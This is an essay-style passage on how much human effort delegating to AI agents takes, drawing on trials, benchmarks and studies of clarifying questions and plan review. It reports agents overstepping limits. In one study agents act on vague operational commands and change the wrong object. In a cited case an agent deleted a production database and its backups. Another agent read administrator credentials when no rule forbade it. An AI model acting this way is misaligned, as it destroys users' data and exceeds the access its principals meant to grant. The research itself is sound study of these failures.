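The best evidence on working time comes from METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

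To find out why, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in slices of about ten seconds. They analysed the 74 recordings that passed their checks, 44 of them from tasks that allowed AI. In those 44, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time prompting, sat idle somewhat more, and did less coding and searching than on tasks without AI.

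A task that takes 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI. Reviewing and waiting took 13% of the 119 minutes, or about 15 of the 19 extra minutes. The other four, plus whatever time the AI saved on coding and searching, went on prompting, idling and everything else. Prompting probably wasn't the main cause of the slowdown, and the researchers didn't list prompting time among the 21 possible causes they examined.

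But the trial began timing developers only after they had decided what to do and done some of the decomposition. They had to define every task before a coin flip determined whether they could use AI, and the researchers asked them to break up any task longer than two hours. This order kept the comparison fair, because nobody could change the size of a task after learning whether AI was allowed. It also means that the trial covers only part of the specification cost, the work of explaining a defined task to an AI.

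In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

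Another problem for METR is more relevant here. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, then found it hard to say how long either had taken. Someone who writes a prompt for one agent, checks a second's work and answers a third within ten minutes has split that time across three tasks. Specification time will become harder to measure as more people work like this.

Automatic logs don't rely on people's memory, but they have other limitations. *TraceLab* (2026) analyses logs of coding agents and counts the time before each new message from the user as human thinking. This makes up 92.3% of session time, mainly because people leave sessions open for hours or days. Capping each gap between messages at one hour lowers the share to 64.3%. That still includes time spent reading the agent's output and taking breaks, so it is an upper limit on the human's effort between messages.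 The logs also miss the time users spend writing their first request, which is the only request in the median session.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) recorded people "vibe coding", or describing software to an AI and judging it mostly by how it runs. They prompted most in the first quarter of a session and spent the second half mainly inspecting results. The AI was generating for 119 minutes, a quarter of the recorded time. The builders watched for 61% of those minutes and did something productive for 13%. The break-even formula leaves out the agent's working time on the assumption that the principal can do something else, but these builders mostly didn't. The median wait before their attention shifted was eight seconds, too short to start anything useful.

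Longer agent runs should make it easier for developers to do other work while they wait. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects real sessions with coding agents, agents worked for an average of 6.3 minutes on a request to write code. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described runs of 20 to 25 minutes for prototypes. Developers who leave an agent alone that long have fewer chances to correct a poor instruction, so they have more reason to write a careful one.

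*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) times prompt writing separately from monitoring the agent, reviewing its output, coding by hand and idling. Two researchers independently labelled a fifth of the video and agreed well (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect). However, the recording alone doesn't show why a developer is looking at code. They may be checking what the agent did or working out what to ask for next. The second is specification work, so the time spent typing prompts leaves out some of the thinking that goes into a specification.

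### What users say it costs them

Surveys can also cover the thinking. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked users of coding agents what had taken up their time, and 67 gave substantive answers. About half mentioned wrong or low-quality output, 24% mentioned trouble with things such as set-up, credentials and outages, 21% mentioned prompting, supplying context and steering, and 18% mentioned checking. Some answers fell into more than one group. The percentages are shares of respondents, not of hours, so the 21% represents about 14 people. It also leaves out the wrong output that comes from vague requests.

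In the same survey, 31% of technical users of agents said that agents had raised their mental load, and 51% said that agents had lowered it.

In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. By the 1/d ceiling, somebody who really works three times as fast can spend at most a third of the old time on specifying, checking and everything else they still do themselves. I would not rely on the threefold estimate, and neither does METR, whose own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. The developers in METR's first trial thought they had been 20% faster when they had been 19% slower. People who misjudge their total time that badly are unlikely to estimate accurately how much of it they spent writing instructions.

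### What it takes to write a benchmark task

A second, indirect source is the work of people who build tests for AI, because they have to write tasks that a stranger could carry out. *GDPval*, which Mollick used, is the best documented of these tests. OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks for GDPval from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The company accepted fewer than one in ten applicants to write them. The writers had 14 years' experience on average and had passed an interview, a training course and a quiz. Each task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete the task with the material provided.

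A benchmark task takes more work to make than an ordinary specification because it includes things a principal wouldn't have to make. Each GDPval task has a written request, often some reference files, and an expert's finished work to compare with the AI's. Only the request is a specification. Collecting the files is closer to building the agent's environment, and a principal usually has them already, though the agent may still need access. The 24% of survey answers about set-up and credentials describe the everyday version of this work.

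In another way, the benchmark writers had an easier job than a principal with a new goal, who doesn't know what a good answer looks like before writing the request. The benchmark writers knew because they based each task on work that a professional had already produced.

Longer tasks may also need more background. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks that Snorkel AI wrote for other occupations. These tasks would take an expert a median of 4.0 hours and come with a median of six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for GDPval's public tasks. Snorkel AI deliberately wrote tasks that draw on many sources, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

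Figures from Patwardhan and colleagues imply that trying GPT-5 on a task first saves time on average only if the request takes less than 44 minutes to write. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review an AI's attempt, and GPT-5 beat the human expert 39% of the time. Trying GPT-5 first, and having the expert do the task if the attempt falls short, therefore takes about 360 minutes on average, a saving of 44. This calculation leaves out the time spent writing the request.

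Better models raise this limit, to about three hours at GPT-5.2's success rate of 72%. With an agent that never failed, the expert could spend almost five hours writing the request and still break even. Few people would take that long to describe a seven-hour task they understood, so for work of this kind, writing time matters less as models improve. This doesn't apply to tasks that nobody has defined, which GDPval excludes. Patwardhan and colleagues note that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is.

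### What a good specification takes

The main skill is knowing what information to include. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting their requests to 42% of the original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and struggled in particular to work out the context. Better phrasing would not have restored the missing details.

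The researchers also tested a long prompt of general advice, used for every task, that told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting. The share of agents that inspected their own work rose from 15% to 97%, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. One skilled writer can serve thousands of users with a prompt like that because anyone can copy it, but it can't supply knowledge specific to one firm, such as which column in a spreadsheet is out of date.

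Experts leave things out too. The specialists who graded GDPval's public tasks rated 8% of them underspecified and 3% overspecified, even though the tasks had been screened and reviewed. A principal who writes in a hurry with no reviewer will probably do worse.

Experience with AI tools is a weaker predictor of speed-up than one might expect. In METR's first trial, developers who had used the AI code editor Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer reported over 100 hours of use, and including that person brings the speed-up for this group to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, and the trial tested skill with a tool more than skill at writing specifications.

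The developers overestimated the benefit of AI overall, but they were better at choosing which tasks to give it. The more time they expected to save on a task, the less AI slowed them down, and on the tasks where they expected to save the most, it didn't slow them down. Knowing a task well didn't help, and developers seem to have lost more time on the tasks they knew best. This is probably because an expert does such a task quickly and much of what they know is unwritten. One developer said the team knew it had to keep a certain line of code for an odd case of backwards compatibility, but that this was very hard to explain to the model.

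None of these people were beginners. The Google participants delegated to AI routinely, the GDPval writers had long careers, and METR's developers had made 1,500 contributions each on average. Beginners probably have a harder time, since they may not know which facts matter. The man planning his renovation could tell the AI to consult the planning department only because he knew it had a say, and someone who had never renovated a house could leave that out however clearly they wrote.

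### Writing it once, or having the agent write it

Standing instructions spread the effort over many tasks. *Codified Context* (2026) follows 283 sessions over 70 days on a complex codebase with background documents that an agent can consult. More than 80% of the human's prompts were 100 words or fewer, and each set off about six further agent turns on average. Only 4.3% of the substantive prompts went into building the background documents. That figure may understate the effort, because it counts prompts rather than time, and a request to write down how the whole system fits together takes more thought than a request to fix a button. Without a comparison project, it is also unclear whether the prompts would have been longer without the documents.

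Agents can also write the first draft. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* had agents draft and check product requirements documents, which set out what a product must do. This doesn't show how much of their own time the developers saved.

The Google participants wanted help earlier. Several said that people often begin a project without knowing clearly what they want, and they hoped for an AI that would question them, point out ambiguities and object to a bad plan. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an agent could first do a small version of the job, such as a literature review of only a few papers. The user might then learn that the agent can't open a particular library, and list others in the instructions. The researchers haven't built or tested this, but if it works, it would reveal gaps that the user had no reason to anticipate.

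## What agents do with gaps in their instructions, and what asking recovers

The Google participants wanted an AI that would question them before it started work. The value of those questions depends on what an agent does when its instructions are incomplete and it doesn't ask.

### Cutting a specification to its user story

In August, Smékal (2026, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*) cut parts out of specifications to see how much they mattered. The five tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of bug reports from open-source software, in which automatic tests decide whether a fix works. Each full specification had eight sections: a header, a user story, acceptance scenarios, edge cases, functional requirements, key entities, success criteria and assumptions. One task concerned a library for scientific data that silently changed the number format of a dataset's labels when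 a user combined dimensions. Its full specification was 600 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that language models process). The shortest version was 129 tokens and had only the header and the user story, which described the fault and suggested comparing the format before and after.

An agent running the open-weight model Kimi K3 attempted every version 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort. Cutting everything but the header and user story raised the cost of a run by 29.7%, with a 90% interval from 5.1% to 58.7%. The share of bugs fixed fell by 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −7.4 to +3.6 points. The agent took 16.4% more turns, so it probably spent the extra money finding information that was in the longer text. Even the rise in cost isn't quite certain, because a 95% interval just includes zero. The increase ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on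 the data library.

The extra cost is small compared with the value of the principal's time. A typical run cost 12 cents at the lowest effort and 56 cents at the highest, so a 30% increase adds about 17 cents at most. The text that Smékal removed averaged about 550 tokens, or roughly 400 words, which would take 24 minutes to write at the Google participants' pace of 17 words a minute. Few people would spend that long to save 17 cents a run unless they planned to run the same instruction hundreds of times. Smékal had a language model draft the specifications, which is faster, but still edited them by hand.

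Removing the requirements, edge cases, key entities, assumptions or success criteria changed the cost by at most 5.4%, and if anything lowered it. The acceptance scenarios were the only single section whose removal had a clear effect. They describe concrete cases, for example that when a user combines dimensions in a dataset whose labels have a certain format, the format stays the same. Without them the agent needed 7.0% more turns on average, 20.1% more at the lowest thinking effort and 2.1% more at the highest. The success criteria stated the same behaviour in general terms, and the agent did just as well without them.

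Smékal also tried a prompt that contained only the failing test's output. At the lowest effort, it was the cheapest realistic version on four of the five tasks. An engineer already has that output on the screen, so this specification takes no writing. For bugs like these, copying the test output helps the principal more than writing a good description of the fault.

People also attach standing instructions to every request. Smékal cites earlier work suggesting that ready-made instructions can raise the cost without improving results, and notes that users pay for them on every run, although they help only when the model wouldn't have found the answer by itself. A file that a team writes about its own code may be more useful, because it can record facts that the code doesn't show.

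### Guessing which one the user meant

Agents that operate live computer systems cope much worse with gaps. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested them on routine operations such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They built 69 tasks from documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools. For each task they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how exactly it named the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to other people's work. The system and the right action were the same in all 32 versions. Five combinations of model and agent software ran every version, with nobody approving individual commands.

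Agents acted in 70.9% of runs when the instruction gave the object's full name, and still acted in 59.5% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several objects. Of the runs in which agents acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with the full name to 8.6% with the vaguest reference, and the share that changed a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible candidate from the context and acted on it. Vagueness about the action did less harm, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

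Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, agents changed a wrong object or went further than necessary 27.0% to 46.3% of the time, depending on the combination. Ji and colleagues lead with a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, which covers only the runs in which the agent acted. About a third of actions went wrong even when the instruction named the object in full, so vague references don't explain all of the errors. Other parts of those instructions could still be vague, though.

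Agents acted almost as often when the instruction put the operation on a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when the consequences were contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which an agent, reportedly working on a test copy of a system at the company PocketOS, deleted the production database and its backups. Their own experiment was limited to Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and larger models might hesitate more. A human operator also has context that the simulated systems lacked, such as a conversation that morning about which branch to delete.

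### What the surroundings reveal

An agent can find out more without asking when it handles the bug reports than when it handles the infrastructure commands. The agent fixing the data library could run it, watch the number format change and trace the cause. But three old branches look much alike, and the repository has no record of which one the user meant. An agent can also detect a wrong fix by running the code again, and then try something else. If it deletes the wrong branch, the command succeeds without any sign of the mistake, and the branch is gone.

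Smékal's cuts also removed less information than their length suggests, because the eight sections described the same behaviour repeatedly and the user story kept the essential fact. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite bug reports from the same collection to remove whole kinds of information, such as error messages. Across 700 rewritten reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

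That agent ran a much weaker model than Kimi K3, which solved four of Smékal's five tasks at least 98% of the time. A stronger model would probably recover more. Some of these old public bugs and their fixes may also have been in Kimi K3's training data. Smékal's result is therefore good evidence that repetition in a specification is worth little, but it gives little reason to think that agents can do without information.

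Office work is often more like the infrastructure commands. When OpenAI's researchers cut details from the GDPval requests, GPT-5 had trouble working out the context. If it had taken a figure from the wrong column, no automatic test would have caught the mistake.

### Gaps that stop the work and gaps that don't

Agents are more likely to ask when they can't continue. For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder or reporting on access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and the others omitted or blurred the goal (what to produce), the context (which files and sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees), for 20,160 runs. To succeed, an agent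 had to finish the task and respect the constraints of the complete version, even if its own instructions left them out.

Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the outcome of every run in which an agent asked a question with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version. This assumes that the user's reply fills every gap and that the agent uses it as well as if it had known from the start, so the estimates are probably too high.

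| What the instructions lacked | Succeeded without answers | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – | – |
| A clear goal | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Any goal | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Clear context | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Key context | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Clear constraints | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Any constraints | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

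When instructions left out the goal, agents had little to work on and asked questions in about a third of runs. Answers would raise their success by an estimated 24 points, by far the largest gain. When key context was missing, agents seldom asked and searched for it instead, using 166,000 tokens per run, compared with 107,000 with complete instructions. When constraints were missing, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule they hadn't been told about.

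The zero in the last row is partly an artefact of the design, because the tasks supply tools that lead to off-limits material and the scoring applies rules that the agent never received. But a careful newcomer would follow some of those rules anyway. In a task about creating a storage bucket, one agent left a packet of administrator credentials alone when its instructions were complete, but read it in all three runs when the prohibition was missing.

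Huang and colleagues advise users to state first which actions and data they permit, then the result they want, then the inputs. This order makes sense for a user with little time, because a prohibition usually takes one sentence and an agent is less likely to ask about prohibitions than about anything else.

Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agents asked more often as the object's name grew vaguer, but barely more often when a mistake would do more damage. Their explanation is that an agent that can see three branches has an obvious question to ask the user, while a dangerous command isn't missing any information.

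Agents that stop before finishing a task don't always ask the user a question. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the model GLM-5.3 with no goal, it left the task unfinished without breaking a rule in 112 runs, and it asked the user a question in only 55 of them. When an agent stops without asking, the time the user spent waiting for it is wasted.

How often an agent asks depends a lot on the harness. In Ji and colleagues' test, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, another coding agent, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Ji and colleagues suspect that agents ask more when the harness has a built-in tool for asking the user, though they didn't test this by adding one. If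 they are right, developers could get existing models to ask more often by adding such a tool.

### A client who knows every answer

Other researchers tell the agent to ask questions and provide someone to answer them. The fullest test of this kind is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which drew 100 tasks from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of the paper's authors. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, read the original request and the messages between client and freelancer, and listed the requirements, including some that the messages only implied. Two reviewers then checked that each task's requirements, questions and tests were consistent.

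The agent receives an incomplete request and a starter project. It inspects the files and questions a simulated client, which is a copy of a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, that has the full requirements. Another copy reviews each reply before the agent sees it. The agent can ask as many questions as it likes, but the client won't reveal the whole specification on request, so the agent has to ask about particular points. When the agent decides it knows enough, it builds the software with no further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test.

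Li and colleagues tested two of the cheaper models under three conditions: no questions, questions before coding, and complete requirements from the start. In a further variant, the agent could keep asking questions while it wrote the code. The table shows the share of the 100 tasks that passed.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements | Questions also during coding |
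|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 13% |

Asking questions first recovered 62% of what GPT-5.6 Luna lost to the incomplete request, and 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash lost. Seven other models were tested only in the questions-first condition. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of tasks (95% interval 58% to 76%), followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. These three were not tested with complete requirements, so it is unknown how many of Astra's 33 failures came from poor questioning and how many from poor programming.

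The 6% probably overstates the harm that gaps do. Automatic tests call the software in one particular way, with fixed field names and a fixed output format, and an agent that can't ask questions can rarely guess all of these. A real client who found an unexpected field name would ask for a change rather than reject the whole program. GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of individual requirements without asking questions, 82.7% with questions and 93.2% when given complete requirements. The ranking is the same, but the agent that asked nothing does far better by this measure.

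Agents could ask as many questions as they liked, but they stopped early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Agents inferred some of the rest from the starter files. They also misunderstood some requirements that the client had fully explained, answering wrongly on 2.8% to 6.4% of these when Li and colleagues quizzed them afterwards.

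The result for questions during coding is surprising, since more chances to ask should help. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers as they revised their code. That may be a weakness of these two models that better ones don't share. The simulated client also had nothing to learn from seeing an unfinished program, whereas many real clients do.

The largest difference from real life is that the simulated client knows every requirement. SWE-Clar tests whether an agent can extract a specification that somebody already has, but many people starting a project haven't decided what they want. There are hints of this in the Upwork conversations. Of the requirements that clients stated after the first request, an average of 69.2% came in the first quarter of the exchange, measured by time, so nearly a third came later. For this analysis, Li and colleagues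 used the final version of any requirement that a client had changed.

Even a client with perfect knowledge sometimes gives bad answers. The reviewing copy sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and 46% of those went from wrong to right. Real clients have no one to check their replies, and most would be answering from memory.

### Which questions deserve an answer

Each question takes time that the principal hoped to save, so an agent needs a way to choose which ones to ask. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected result if the agent asks it, minus the expected result if the agent carries on without it. Suppose an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking when the traveller has to arrive would help it choose, but asking which airline they prefer would only reveal something about the traveller.

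For a single gap, the rule is simple. Let w be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L the hours that a wrong guess would cost the principal, and a the hours that answering takes. If the agent uses the answer correctly, the question is worth asking when

wL > a.

In the earlier example of a program with 300 choices, three wrong guesses remained among the 291 choices that the clinic didn't mention, so w is about 1% for each. If an answer takes one minute, a question is worth asking only when a wrong guess would waste more than 97 minutes. Asking about all 291 would take the clinic almost five hours. But an agent that knew where people's wishes tend to be unusual could perhaps narrow the doubtful choices to 15, including the three wrong guesses. That would raise w to 20%, and a question would be worth asking whenever a wrong guess would waste more than five minutes.

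The rule gives L, the size of the possible damage, as much weight as w. Ji and colleagues' agents responded to uncertainty about the object but hardly at all to L. A principal can make up for this by requiring approval for any irreversible action, as Ji and colleagues recommend for changes to shared systems.

The CLEAT method measures a question's value directly during training. From one point in a conversation, it lets the agent ask a particular question in some continuations and proceed without asking in others, then compares the results. A small separate model learns to predict the difference, and the agent asks only when the prediction is positive. The value depends on the agent as well as the question, because an agent that ignores the answer gains nothing from it. With a small 4-billion-parameter model, the method beat the best alternative by 13.2 points on a set of travel-planning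 tasks. It also did 6.5 points better on a test of judging whether a request is incomplete, which the same model got right only 66% of the time without training.

Agents also need to ask questions that the user can answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues sorted GPT-5's questions about incomplete bug reports by whether the original report contained the answer. Users can usually supply what they can see or do, such as an error message, a version number, or the output of a command, but usually not the order in which a program's internal components run. Concrete information, above all details of the error, was also the most strongly associated with success, although the estimates for the different kinds of information overlap. This agrees with Smékal's finding that a pasted test failure was an effective prompt that took little work to write.

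Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to prefer questions that users could answer and that were relevant to success. On 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user, an agent fixed 22.4% with no questions, 35.6% after GPT-5's questions and 36.8% after CLARITI's. With the complete reports it fixed 41.6%. The gap between GPT-5 and CLARITI is three reports, which means little. The more important difference is that CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

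Only about 37% of either model's questions asked for missing information that the original report could supply, or roughly two of GPT-5's five questions and one of CLARITI's three. The user still has to spend time reading the others and working out that they can't answer them or already have.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. When they trained CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain the drop in success. Something else in the training may have caused it.

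### What the principal still pays

When an agent asks good questions, it takes over part of the work of specifying a task. It finds the points the request leaves open, orders them, and turns the answers into a usable description of the task. The person making the request no longer has to foresee every gap, which is the part of the work that people do badly.

The earlier break-even formula gives a rough estimate of the time that questions save. Suppose a job would take the principal 40 hours by hand. Questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 6% to 49%, and the same gain here would save 0.43 × 40, or about 17 hours on average. The principal comes out ahead if answering the questions takes less time than that. Complete requirements would raise the rate by another 26 points and save another 10.4 hours, so writing everything down in advance is better only if it takes less than 10.4 hours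 longer than answering questions. On an eight-hour job, that limit falls to about two hours.

Answering probably takes much less than 17 hours. If the 4,418 replies came from the nine models' 900 conversations, agents asked about five questions per job. At 15 minutes each, answering them would take an hour and a quarter. But SWE-Clar's client has exact answers ready, including the conditions, exceptions and field names. A person might have to consult a colleague, look something up or make a decision they had been putting off, and the length of the reply doesn't reflect that time. None of these experiments timed a person answering.

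The timing of the questions also matters to the principal, who can answer them in one sitting if they all come at the start. Questions that come one at a time over an afternoon interrupt the principal's other work, and they hold up the agent if nobody is there to reply. Li and colleagues put all the questions before the coding because clients may not stay available through a long project. This also produced better software with the two models they tested both ways.

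When a requirement never comes up in the conversation, the agent guesses, and the principal has to check the result. Having the agent explain the job back before it starts can catch some mistakes sooner. SWE-Clar includes a version of this, in which a separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answers questions about 512 requirements. When the copy answered incorrectly, the finished software met the requirement 34% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 86% to 91% when it answered correctly.

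A quiz like this would help more with weak agents than with strong ones. GPT-5.6 Luna had correctly explained only about a third of the requirements it later failed to build, so a careful listener could have caught the rest. GPT-6 Astra had correctly explained about two-thirds of the requirements it later got wrong. The quiz would also work only if the principal knew the right answers and thought of the right questions.

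## Whether judging a proposed plan is easier than making one

If plan approval works well, the argument that delegation leaves the hardest part with the human is much weaker, because the agent proposes how to split the goal into tasks and the human only has to judge whether the split is good.

People often rely on being able to judge plans they could not have made. A family that could not design a house can look at an architect's drawings and see that the kitchen will be dark. Having the agent draft the plan could also save a lot of time. In the earlier example of the eight-hour task, a principal who spent 3.5 hours on the specification lost time by delegating. If the agent drafted the plan and the principal needed 20 minutes to read and correct it, the average total would fall from 8.5 hours to about 5.3, provided the agent's plan was as good as the principal's own.

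In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposes the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a large body of code written by a language model. People are bad at finding bugs, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. Similarly, a second agent could point out a doubtful step in a plan for a person to check.

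### When checking is easy

Suppose a school has to fit 60 lessons into 30 weekly periods and 4 rooms. There are about 10¹¹⁷ ways to fill the grid, and finding one that suits everybody can take days. Checking a finished timetable takes perhaps half an hour. The checker confirms that all 60 lessons appear, then compares the lessons that share a period, at most 6 pairs in each of 30 periods, to confirm that no teacher or class is in two places at once.

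Timetables are easy to check because somebody has already listed the constraints, and any breach is visible on the page. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives Sudoku as a similar case, and adds that people can make other work easier to check by preparing in advance, for instance by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. Checking is therefore easy partly because the person delegating the task has already done the specification work, which takes time too. If the school forgot to list that one teacher leaves at noon on Thursdays, a timetable that gives that teacher a Thursday afternoon class will still pass the check.

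Suppose a furniture maker receives a plan to close its shops and sell online. The owner can read the plan in an hour, but whether it is any good depends on what customers and competitors do over the next five years. Forecasting that takes much the same knowledge as making a good plan. Even after five years, the owner may not know whether the plan was good, because sales could have risen for some other reason. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes one sentence to propose and years to test.

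Leike's principle holds best when somebody claims to have found a flaw, since the person checking only has to look in one place. Confirming that a plan has no serious flaw means checking all of it. If the second agent raises no objection, the principal learns only that the agent didn't find a flaw. *The Verification Horizon* makes the stronger claim that for coding agents, checking work reliably has become harder than producing it, partly because any test is only a proxy for what the person wanted.

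Most plans that an agent would propose have some parts that are easy to check and others that are harder to judge. The clinic's manager can check the steps of a reminder system much as one checks a timetable, but deciding whether to use reminders at all is more like the furniture maker's decision.

### What a reader of a plan cannot see

Suppose the clinic asks an agent for a way to have fewer missed appointments, and the agent proposes only a reminder system. The plan has five steps: export the next day's appointments, match them to phone numbers, send each patient a text they can answer to confirm or cancel, record the answers, and compare the number of missed appointments after a month. The manager reads it in five minutes and sees that the draft text reveals the reason for the visit. She might not have thought to forbid that in advance, so reviewing the plan helped.

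She is less likely to notice that no step checks whether the phone numbers are current. To see that a step is missing, a reader has to compare the plan with a fuller one in their head, and only someone who has run a reminder system is likely to have one. Most people do have one for routine work, so an accountant who reads a plan for closing the monthly books will spot at once that it leaves out the bank reconciliation. For unfamiliar work, spotting an omission takes nearly the same expertise as writing the plan. A family buying a house can see that the kitchen is dark but would probably not notice a missing drain, which is one reason building inspectors exist.

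Options that the agent never considered are harder still to notice, because the plan looks complete without them. The five steps make a complete reminder system, and nothing in them suggests overbooking or asking patients why they didn't come. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two plans can produce the same report, one by processing approved records locally and the other by sending a broader dataset to an outside analysis service. Somebody who sees only the second plan can confirm that it needs the requested access, but not that another plan would need less.

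The agent may also have misread the goal. Suppose it tried to reduce the number of appointments marked "missed" in the booking system. Of every 100 patients who used to miss an appointment, 20 now come, 40 cancel by text and 40 still don't turn up. The count falls by 60%, so the comparison in the last step shows a success. The clinic can give the cancelled slots to other people, but 80 of the 100 patients still haven't seen a doctor. If the manager wanted those patients treated, checking the plan step by step wouldn't reveal the problem, because every step is right for the goal the agent assumed.

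### Agenda control

The manager would probably approve the reminder plan, and she would be right to if the only alternative were doing nothing. Political economists have studied how much influence this kind of choice gives to whoever writes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, looked at public bodies that put a budget to a local vote. Voters can't propose a different budget, and if they reject the one on offer, spending reverts to a level fixed by law.

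For example, suppose the manager alone must approve any change to the staff hours per week that the clinic spends on missed appointments. The clinic now spends 0, her ideal is 4, and she minds being too high as much as being too low. She therefore prefers anything between 0 and 8 to the present state, and finds 8 exactly as bad as 0. A colleague who wants 8 can propose 8, and she has no reason to refuse. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that people vote yes when indifferent. Otherwise the colleague could propose 7.9.) The colleague gets everything they wanted, and the manager is no better off than before, although she would have preferred 4.

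If the clinic already spends q hours, with q below 4, she will accept at most 8 − q. At 3 hours, the colleague can get no more than 5. The worse the present state, the more the proposer can gain. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. By the same reasoning, principals should be most careful with plans for whatever is going worst, which is where they are most tempted to accept the first plan that helps.

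This can happen without bad intentions. Romer and Rosenthal's typical proposer is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling. An AI agent probably doesn't aim for 8 hours or work out how much the manager will tolerate, but its defaults may differ from what she wants. If it proposes its usual 6 hours, she accepts and ends up 2 hours from her ideal instead of 4, which is half of the improvement she could have had. Requiring her approval rules out only the plans that are worse for her than the present state.

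Some evidence suggests that such defaults can be hard to shift. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gave models 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. With neutral wording, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the more cautious or principled option in all 50 runs of every dilemma. Park then added pressures such as looming bankruptcy, testing 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure. GPT-5-mini came to favour the other option in 15 of them and Claude in only one. Many people would welcome Claude's firmness here. The dilemmas also concern matters such as safety and honesty, where companies train their models to be firm, and both models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how a current agent would plan a reminder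 system. But they do suggest that two principals could receive different plans for the same request because they use different vendors.

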